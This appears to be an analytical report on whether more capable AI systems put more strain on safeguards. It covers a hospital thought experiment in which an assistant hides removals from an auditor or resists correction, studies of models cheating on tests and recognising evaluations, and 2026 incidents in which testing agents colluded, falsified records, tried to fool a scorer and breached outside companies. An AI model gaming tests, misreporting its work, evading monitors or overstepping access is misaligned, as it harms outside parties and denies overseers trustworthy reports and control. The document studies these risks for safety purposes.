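A more capable misaligned system should be better at recognizing a test and behaving well until it is over, which raises its chance of passing. If this chance rises from 10% to 90%, the risk that a system that passed is misaligned rises from 1% to 9% when misalignment is rare, and from 47% to 89% when it is common. The test then protects developers less even if their system happens to be aligned, because they can't tell whether it is.

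LeCun's plan to add new terms to the objective has the same limitation, since it works well only for faults that people notice in time. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares the remaining faults to a security hole in a government computer system, which staff may notice only after an intruder is inside and already acting against them.

### One waiting list and three assistants

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on its waiting list and tells an AI assistant to make the list shorter. The staff measure progress by counting the names on the list. A rule forbids removing anyone who still needs treatment, and once a month an auditor checks 20 of the removed names.

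The assistant could schedule operations more efficiently, so that 100 patients are treated sooner and come off the list. It could also write to everyone on the list and remove any patient who doesn't reply within a week. That would remove another 200 names, but most of those patients would still need treatment.

An aligned assistant wants the patients to get treatment. A weak version might send the letters by mistake, because it assumes that people who don't reply have recovered. A more capable version realizes that some of them are away or too ill to answer. It also finds a better schedule that takes 150 names off instead of 100, and it tells the staff that their count has a loophole. Greater capability lowers the load on the count, the rule and the auditor, just as Pope and Turner would expect. (Some load remains, since even this assistant can make mistakes, and the hospital may give it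 harder jobs as it improves.)

Suppose an assistant has slightly wrong aims, in that it tries to make the list shorter but has no intention of deceiving anyone. A weak version thinks only of better scheduling and looks exactly like the aligned assistant. A more capable version also thinks of the letters, and sends them because they remove twice as many names. Greater capability therefore raises the load on the count and the rule, even though the assistant isn't hostile. The auditor can still detect the problem easily. The letters account for 200 of the 300 names removed, so a random check of 20 is practically certain to include some of those 200, and the assistant will explain what it did if anyone asks. When the hospital bans the letters, the assistant goes back to scheduling until it thinks of another method.

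A misaligned assistant might want to keep control of the list whatever the hospital wants, and might use a low count to stop the staff from interfering. A weak version sends the letters, falsifies a few records clumsily and gets caught. A more capable version works out that the auditor checks only names from the last week of each month, and makes its illegitimate removals earlier in the month. If the auditor starts checking the whole month, the assistant looks for another way to hide them. Greater capability raises the load on all the safeguards, including any that the hospital adds later, but the auditor may well report fewer problems.

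Whether the reply is true depends partly on whether the assistant with slightly wrong aims counts as misaligned. If it does, then only misaligned systems put a growing load on their safeguards, but "misaligned" covers a great many systems, because hardly anyone expects developers to get a system's aims exactly right. If it doesn't, the reply is false as stated.

Shah's point about uncertainty could still prevent the harm. Suppose this assistant is 80% sure that the staff only want a shorter list, in which case the letters are worth 200 points, one for each name. If the staff actually want patients to get treatment, the letters cost 2,000 points. The expected value of sending them is

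$$0.8\times 200-0.2\times 2{,}000=-240,$$

so the assistant doesn't send them, or asks first. But if it is 95% sure, the expected value is +90 and it sends them. The decision changes at about 91%. A more capable assistant should usually understand the staff better, which would make it less sure of the wrong answer. It could also become more confident for a bad reason, for example because the staff have praised it every month for a low count.

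The hospital might also replace the count with a better measure, such as how long patients wait for treatment. An assistant that cares about the length of the list this month has little reason to object, but one that wants the list to stay short for the next ten years has a reason to prevent the change, and if it is very capable, it might find a way. Its aims would be no more mistaken than before, but it would now be working against the hospital. Christiano himself warned that if a system cooperates with correction only to further its long-term values, a slight difference between those values and its overseer's could turn it against the overseer.

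### Do small errors shrink or grow?

In 2017, Christiano proposed avoiding this problem by training a system to do what its overseer wants in the short term, instead of giving it long-term values. This normally includes being corrigible, which means accepting correction and helping with it. Christiano's system would turn off because its overseer wanted it to, whereas Soares had tried to balance a system's incentives around its off switch. Christiano thinks that even a rough understanding of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them.

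Christiano next considers systems that are only roughly right. Such a system knows that its overseer would want its errors fixed, so it helps to find them. When it designs a successor, it tries to give it the overseer's preferences rather than its own distorted copy of them. Christiano calls the range of systems for which this works a basin of attraction, because they all move towards the same point. He adds that a more capable system will be better at predicting what its overseer would object to. If he is right, the assistant with slightly wrong aims would become safer as it became more capable. It would think of the letters, realize that the staff might object, and ask them.

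Christiano admits that corrigibility learned through training can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that some small changes would take a system out of the basin of corrigibility. Yudkowsky similarly worries that a system may follow a principle reliably while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle later and act on it in extreme ways.

Another critic imagines an AI that resolves to help its supervisor in every case except one that will probably never come up, in which the supervisor tries to hurt someone else the AI cares about. Even that small exception means the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admits that this is a made-up story about a rather human AI, but says the original argument for the basin seems to rest on one too.

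Jeremy Gillen makes the most detailed case against the basin in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He imagines shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They soon fix the leaks, the drag and the poor handling under load, but once the ship passes all the lake tests, the tests stop helping. The customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so the builders also have to estimate the strongest waves and calculate how strong each part must be.

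Gillen's equivalent of the storm is an AI system that has helped with ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Such a system may show faults that never appeared in the laboratory. His examples come from human psychology. People can fail to notice a desire until it comes within reach, or follow good habits until they examine them and decide they disagree with them. Even an entirely honest AI in this position could fail to warn its developers, because it wouldn't know about the fault either.

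Developers may also be tempted to make a visible fault disappear by training the model on examples of it. The model then passes the tests, but Gillen says nobody can tell whether the training removed the cause or only taught the model to pass. If it only taught the model to pass, the developers have lost their evidence of the fault. He concludes that test-and-fix development is almost certain to fail. That conclusion is much stronger than his evidence, because he reached it by imagining many faults that testing would miss and judging how likely they seemed. He admits that trying hard to think of faults may produce many very implausible ones.

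A small calculation shows what he and Christiano disagree about. Suppose an error in a system's aims does 1.5 times as much harm in each new version as in the one before, because a more capable system acts on it more effectively. Before each release, developers remove half of the errors that tests can reveal and none of the rest. The first version has 9 units of error that tests can reveal and 1 unit that they can't.

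| Version | Testable error | Hidden error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Second | 6.8 | 1.5 | 8.3 |
| Third | 5.1 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Fourth | 3.8 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Fifth | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Seventh | 1.6 | 11.4 | 13.0 |

The total falls until the fourth version and then rises. The developers see only the testable error, which falls every time, so the system keeps looking safer in their tests.

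More generally, if the harm from an error grows by a factor $g$ with each version and people or the system itself correct a share $c$ of the errors, the remaining error is multiplied each time by

$$g(1-c).$$

The error shrinks if $c$ is greater than $1-1/g$, which is one third when $g$ is 1.5. Christiano expects the system to help, so he would put $c$ well above zero even for errors that tests don't reveal. If the system found and reported 40% of these in each version, hidden error would fall by 10% each time instead of rising by 50%. Gillen expects $c$ to be close to zero for hidden errors, because they are hidden from the system as well as its developers. Turner's reply to Shah suggests that $g$ may be close to 1 for many errors, since a small flaw in someone's values doesn't necessarily take over their life. If $g$ is exactly 1, any $c$ above zero makes the error shrink.

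### The form of the argument that survives

The reply works best for monitors and barriers, which act on a finished system. If the hospital's assistant really is aligned, the auditor doesn't need to improve every time the assistant does. Some people who argue that the load rises with capability write as if any sufficiently capable system would push against whatever constrains it, and Pope and Turner give good reasons to reject that.

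The reply is much weaker for the objective, the training method and the tests. Developers use these safeguards to produce and recognize an aligned system, so they can't assume the system is aligned when they ask whether the safeguards will hold. Training searches for high scores regardless of the resulting model's goals. When Gao and colleagues optimized harder against a flawed reward model, the true score eventually fell, although no hostile model was involved. A narrower claim therefore still holds, even without an adversary. Stronger optimization puts more load on a fixed objective or training method wherever flawed behaviour scores better than the acceptable behaviour within reach. Pope's point about pre-training is a reason to expect fewer such flaws.

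Monitors and barriers also face a growing load if more capable systems magnify the errors left by training faster than they help to correct them. A system that began with slightly wrong aims can then become an adversary, and the auditor will have to improve with every version. If more capable systems help to correct the errors faster than they magnify them, the load on later safeguards falls, as Christiano expects.

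## Do more capable models exploit flaws in tasks and tests more often?

Experiments give mixed answers, partly because a single rate of cheating combines two things. A model must be able to exploit a flaw, and it must be inclined to do so. If it finds a workable exploit in a share $a$ of tasks, and uses a share $i$ of the exploits it finds, its exploit rate is

$$a\times i.$$

Suppose an older model finds exploits in 20% of tasks and uses 90% of those it finds, so it exploits 18% of tasks. A newer model finds exploits in 80% of tasks but uses only 10% of them, so it exploits 8%. The newer model puts less load on the tests. But if different instructions or further training led it to use 90% of the exploits it finds, it would exploit 72% of tasks, while the older model could never exceed 20%. A falling rate is therefore good news about how the model behaves now, but it is little evidence of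 how much load the model could produce.

### Larger agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic attempt to measure how exploitation changes with capability. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation they defined a true reward and at least one flawed proxy for it, then trained the agents on the proxy alone. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

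In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that are joining a motorway. The true aim includes short journey times, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Agents with small networks merge and slow the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the slip road and never merge, which can raise the average speed even though the stopped cars never complete their journeys. For example, 20 cars on the motorway might travel at 100 km/h if nobody joins, and at 90 km/h if one car merges at an average of 60 km/h. The average across all 21 cars would be about 89 km/h if the car merges and 95 km/h if it stays stopped.

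| Simulation | Flawed proxies | True reward fell in larger agents | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 response | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the four abrupt cases, the agents' behaviour changed in kind once the network passed a certain size. Anyone who had tested only smaller agents would have seen no sign of the change. Checking the proxy against the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated, usually strongly, in all but one of the tasks that Pan and colleagues examined.

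Other experiments varied capability through training time and precision of control. In a Riverraid task, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the cars reduced the true reward but left the proxy score about the same.

Some of the failures are debatable. The larger insulin agents lowered the patient's health risk. This counted as a failure only because the true reward was based on the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. In one of the Riverraid tasks, agents that flew better did well on both the proxy and the true reward, so the flaw in the proxy hardly mattered.

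The experiment measures ability, since these agents had no inclinations beyond those they learned from the reward. It also comes close to isolating capability, because the simulation, reward and training algorithm stayed the same while the network grew. But the researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine doesn't estimate how often flaws in real tasks become more harmful as capability rises.

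*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports a similar pattern among small language models in a coding environment. A model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with a hack rate of 8%, while base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, finished at 45 to 50%. Training rewarded successful hacks at every size, so the small model's low rate probably reflects a lack of ability. The paper calls this a threshold, but claims it only for that environment.

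### Tests that contradict the instructions

Developers have also trained larger models to follow instructions, so these models may find an exploit and decline to use it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed tasks that mostly measure whether models are inclined to use exploits. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions call for a function that returns 4, the altered test might require 5. Any program that passes has therefore broken the instructions. They told the models that the instructions came first and that they should stop and report any conflict.

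The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 shorter programming problems. Each comes in two versions, one in which a test has the wrong answer and one in which two tests contradict each other. The models could read and edit the tests, which made crude exploits easy, but some models used much more elaborate ones.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the software projects with a wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50% of the projects with contradictory tests, and OpenAI's o3 on about 49%. The models cheated much less often on the shorter problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of those with a wrong answer.

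Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but their results include an exception. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, although they were newer and more capable. That decline is fairly convincing because the benchmark counts every pass as cheating, so the result doesn't depend on anyone spotting it.

Changes to the set-up had larger effects than most differences between models:

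| Model | Change | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stricter instructions, shorter problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Stricter instructions, shorter problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Option to hand the task to a person, software projects | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | Option to hand the task to a person, software projects | 49% | 12% |

All four rows use the version with contradictory tests. The stricter instructions did not change the models' performance on the original problems by a statistically significant amount, so GPT-5 stopped cheating even though it presumably still could have cheated in 92% of cases. The measures work less well on some tasks and models. On the software projects, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and the option to hand over the task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

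Giving models more attempts modestly increased both success and cheating, as the argument about load predicts. When the models could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success rate on the original software tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the contradictory version rose from 33% to 38%.

*ImpossibleBench* can't show how often the load rises in ordinary work, where a capable model can often get full marks honestly.

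### When a harder task makes cheating less likely

If models cheat because they can't succeed honestly, they should cheat more on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games where a program can verify whether a model has cheated. It reports more cheating on harder tasks for most of the models and games.

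By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. Similarly, models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) that had learned to exploit visible tests did so less often on a harder set of programming problems. After reinforcement learning, the highest rate on the harder set was 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

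The results may disagree because difficulty affects both a model's inclination to cheat and its ability to do so. A harder task makes honest success less likely, which gives a model more reason to cheat, but it can also make the exploit harder to carry out. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest success was impossible at every level of difficulty, so difficulty could only affect how hard it was to cheat. A model still had to understand a large piece of software before it could get the altered test to pass. *Countdown-Code* offers the same explanation for its lower rates. In the text games, the exploit may have stayed about equally easy while the game got harder.

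A more capable model finds the same task easier, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at cheating. Which effect is stronger can differ from task to task, as it did in these three studies.

In the text games, a model that kept its memory from one game to the next tended to hack again once it had started. Its capability hadn't changed between games, so its recent history also mattered. Hacking rates from isolated tests may therefore understate how often a model hacks over a long series of jobs.

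### Why comparisons between models mislead

Comparing the cheating rates of eight models doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because their developers used different data, rewards and amounts of reinforcement learning, and may have trained the later models specifically not to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons, because they don't separate a model's size from its training, its architecture, its instructions or the choice of tasks.

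The drop in cheating among Claude models illustrates the problem. Greater capability might have helped the newer models understand that the developers didn't want them to cheat. Or Anthropic might have changed the training in a way that would have reduced cheating in the older model as well. The benchmark results are consistent with both explanations. If capability caused the decline, it should continue with the next model, but if training caused it, it will continue only as long as the training keeps up.

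*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and its sibling R1-Zero, which went through much more reinforcement learning. The exploit rate was 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap*, which calls the result suggestive. The two models come from the same family, so a difference in size can't explain the 23-fold increase. The additional reinforcement learning probably does, but it could have made R1-Zero better at finding exploits, more inclined to use them, or both.

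How a study defines hacking can itself produce a trend with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a set of visible tests and measures hacking by how much worse their programs do on hidden ones. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. Part of a weak model's gap may therefore be incompetence rather than hacking, because the model doesn't understand the task well enough to handle cases it hasn't seen.

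The *SpecBench* result is still evidence against a rising load, whatever the weaker models were trying to do. The visible tests are a safeguard against bad programs, and fewer bad programs passed them when the model was strong. We would expect this if capable models can easily write an honest solution, like the program that sorts lists instead of storing ten answers. But the gap didn't reach zero even for the strongest models, and *SpecBench* warns that better models do not remove the incentive to fit the tests.

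To isolate the effect of capability, developers would have to train models that differed only in size or computing power, then give them all the same flawed tasks. Pan and colleagues did this with small agents. Nobody has published an equivalent study of the largest language models, which are expensive to train.

### Cheating on tests without planted flaws

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on reward hacking a consistent but weak positive signal, based on two studies. In one, researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, although they did so in less than 1% of cases in environments they hadn't trained on. The review accepts that models can do such things but leaves open whether they would under natural conditions.

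Two other investigations come closer to those conditions, because nobody had planted the flaws. In one, METR (2026), an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks prohibited. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software.

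The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 30. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task length is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule but within it under the other two. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

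The model that cheated most often, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not clearly the most capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that it was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, which gives no credit for tasks where a model cheats. That ranking is partly circular, because cheating lowers a model's score even on tasks it might have solved honestly. But METR also looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Its high rate of cheating therefore seems to be due in good part to inclination, and METR adds that the wording of the tasks and instructions can also affect the rate.

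METR could count only the cheating it detected. It found the obviousness of the behaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR says it could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. *ImpossibleBench* doesn't have this problem, but its tasks are artificial. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions.)

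The second investigation, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), came out of a project to build training tasks for coding agents. The researchers wanted difficult tasks, so they ran models repeatedly and examined the tasks where scores varied. On the hard ones, leading models tended to look for an existing copy of the answer instead of working it out. If they didn't find one in the obvious places, some searched further. The researchers describe cheating as pervasive but don't rank the models, so their results don't show whether more capable models cheat more often.

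The two investigations show that current models sometimes exploit real flaws without special encouragement. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in everyday use, because both used automatically scored tasks and *Coding or Cheating?* concentrated on hard ones. The time horizons also show that exploitation can make measurements of capability less reliable, so developers who want to know how capable a model has become need tests it doesn't exploit.

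### Do larger models recognize tests more often?

A test can also understate misbehavior because a model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary uses but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of the test prompts, the test will show a misbehavior rate of 9.8%. If it recognizes 90%, the test will show 1%, although the model still misbehaves in 10% of ordinary uses.

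A model's ability to recognize a test is distinct from its inclination to behave differently when it does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so and acting on it. A model might do the first without the other two.

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for signs inside a model that it recognizes tests. They record the numbers the model computes as it reads test prompts and ordinary prompts, and find the direction in which the two groups differ most on average. They then check whether this direction also separates new prompts. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

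*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. It reports that the signal grows with model size according to a power law, which developers could use to forecast how well larger models will recognize tests. But its main analysis excludes the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, on the grounds that they may have seen some benchmarks during training.

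Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models with the same kind of probe and the same collection of prompts, and included six sizes of Qwen. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Some of his results were:

| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
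|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fell as the models grew. In Qwen 2.5, the probe score went up and down, though the three largest models answered the direct question somewhat better than the three smallest. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

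Both studies report the best score from any layer of each model. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck. This would tend to exaggerate any rise with size, which makes the falling scores in Gemma 2 more striking. A later study of six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), found probe scores above 0.7 in all of them. The signal is therefore common in models of this size, but it probably does not always grow with size.

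A probe finds information in a model that the model may never use. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI measured something closer to behaviour. In September 2025 they reported that a model's recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Because both figures come from the same run, differences between model families can't explain the rise. But training changes a model's habits as well as its abilities, so part of the rise may come from the model mentioning more often what it already recognized.

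The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour is just as mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group found that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often a model acted covertly. Another group found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. When a third group strengthened or weakened models' internal signal of being in a test, the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. Some of the models in *Coding or Cheating?* recognized that they were in a benchmark and exploited it anyway.

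### Risky answers and inconsistent errors

If capability by itself made models hostile, larger models should be more inclined to scheme or resist correction even before developers train them for any task. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trend in 255 models that had only been pre-trained. They trained 85 on each of three collections of text, increasing the computing power up to a hundredfold, and measured the probability each model assigned to the risky answers to a large set of questions about AI behaviour.

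Answers that favoured self-improvement, influence over people and self-replication became more probable with more computing power, but answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction mostly didn't. The probability of answers in favour of resisting correction fell by 0.39 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power on one of the three collections of text, and by only 0.03 points on another. The trend for scheming was practically flat on all three.

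This comparison isolates the effect of computing power much better than a comparison of commercial models does. It measures inclination, and only in the weak sense of which answer a model assigns a higher probability. The models were also tiny by current standards and had no reinforcement learning, which creates most of the pressure to exploit a score. Held and colleagues give good evidence that pre-training with more computing power doesn't by itself produce hostility, but they don't test whether models search for loopholes.

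Even a capable model with the wrong aim would be less dangerous if it pursued that aim inconsistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked the same models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance as a share of total error. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took.

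The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimization procedure. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

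Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as total error falls. Suppose a small model has 60 units of squared bias and 40 of variance, while a larger one has 10 and 15. Incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, but total error falls from 100 to 25. Hägele and colleagues expect capable systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal. That is a reason to expect less adversarial pressure, because such pressure requires a system to keep working against a safeguard over many steps.

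It is a much weaker reason to expect less loophole search. The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful flaws in the objective. They further divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the designers wanted. Greater capability can shrink both the model's departure and the variance, so they worry that if the objective is badly specified, its flaw would cause most of the remaining error.

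When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Developers can reduce inconsistent mistakes by asking a model several times and combining the answers. But if every attempt exploits the same flaw in a test, the combined answer will too.

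## What happened when capable agents met real boundaries in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Researchers had planted the flaws in most of the experiments on cheating, but nobody had planted the flaws in this case, and the damage reached a company that had nothing to do with the test.

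*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact confidential details, but they say the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack.

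### From impossible tasks to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and tells it to retrieve secret data, called a flag, using only that vulnerability. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because the vulnerability gives no access to the flag. As in the list-sorting test with a wrong answer in its key, an agent can earn full marks on these tasks only by cheating.

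Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed they could leave one another messages on a shared system. Within hours, agents using this message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the vulnerability. About 1,200 agents used the board over five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI checked only the flag, so any agent could have submitted it and received full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also read the transcript of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by another route. Hundreds of them therefore tried to deceive a transcript check that didn't exist. They tried to substitute easier versions of the programs, falsify the records of their own work and learn how the scorer operated. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified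 entries, though those entries that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests.

The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part, grew out of these projects. On 11 July, agents broke into the company's servers and spread through them. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined in. The agents obtained private datasets and database records. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

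OpenAI had some warning before the escape. Its agents had used improvised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one agent gained administrator access to the shared system. In early July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI dealt with the flaw, wiped the messages and restarted its experiments on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day. OpenAI's technical report attributes the escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the same report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

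### Loophole search or adversarial pressure?

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and written reasoning can be incomplete. The motive matters because an agent that studies the scorer is preparing to deceive it, not just to copy an answer.

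Much of the evidence fits the view that the agents were searching for loopholes. When they cheated, it was usually because their tasks were impossible, and when they reasoned about false records, they were thinking about an automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

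But like Ben in the statistics exam, the agents looked for another method when they believed that the scorer would reject one, and they worked around automated security checks at both companies. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing the attack by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Ethical doubts sometimes changed what agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

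By the time of the attack, the agents knew that defeating the scorer would serve their aims. The pressure on the scorer was therefore adversarial, although it had started as a search for loopholes only days earlier and nobody has found evidence of a lasting aim against OpenAI. In the hospital example, these agents would fall somewhere between the assistant with slightly wrong aims and the hostile one, because they wanted only a passing score but were prepared to falsify records to get it.

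The comparison with Anna and Ben is imperfect mainly because Anna can go back to studying when her shortcut fails, while an agent with an impossible task had no honest work to go back to. The incident can't show what the same agents would have done with a solvable task. Tens of thousands of agents never appeared on the message board, so many of them may have done as they were told.

The imagined check also affected where the agents searched. They had a cheat that worked, but they expected a safeguard to detect it, so they set it aside and tried more ambitious methods. The load shifted in response to a safeguard, as it did when Pace's prisoners moved their tunnel to block 18. Announcing that a scorer reads transcripts might deter some agents from cheating and lead others to attack the transcripts.

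Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help the others, which a search for a high score doesn't explain. According to an OpenAI researcher, the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might account for this. Their collaboration made the search much stronger. An agent working alone stops when it submits its answer, so it can't use what it learns from being scored, but in a group the others can learn from one member's submission. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A test that could withstand each agent separately might therefore fail against the group.

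### Models that took the internet for a simulation

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it to them.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts and stopped once it recognized that they were real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

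In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real.

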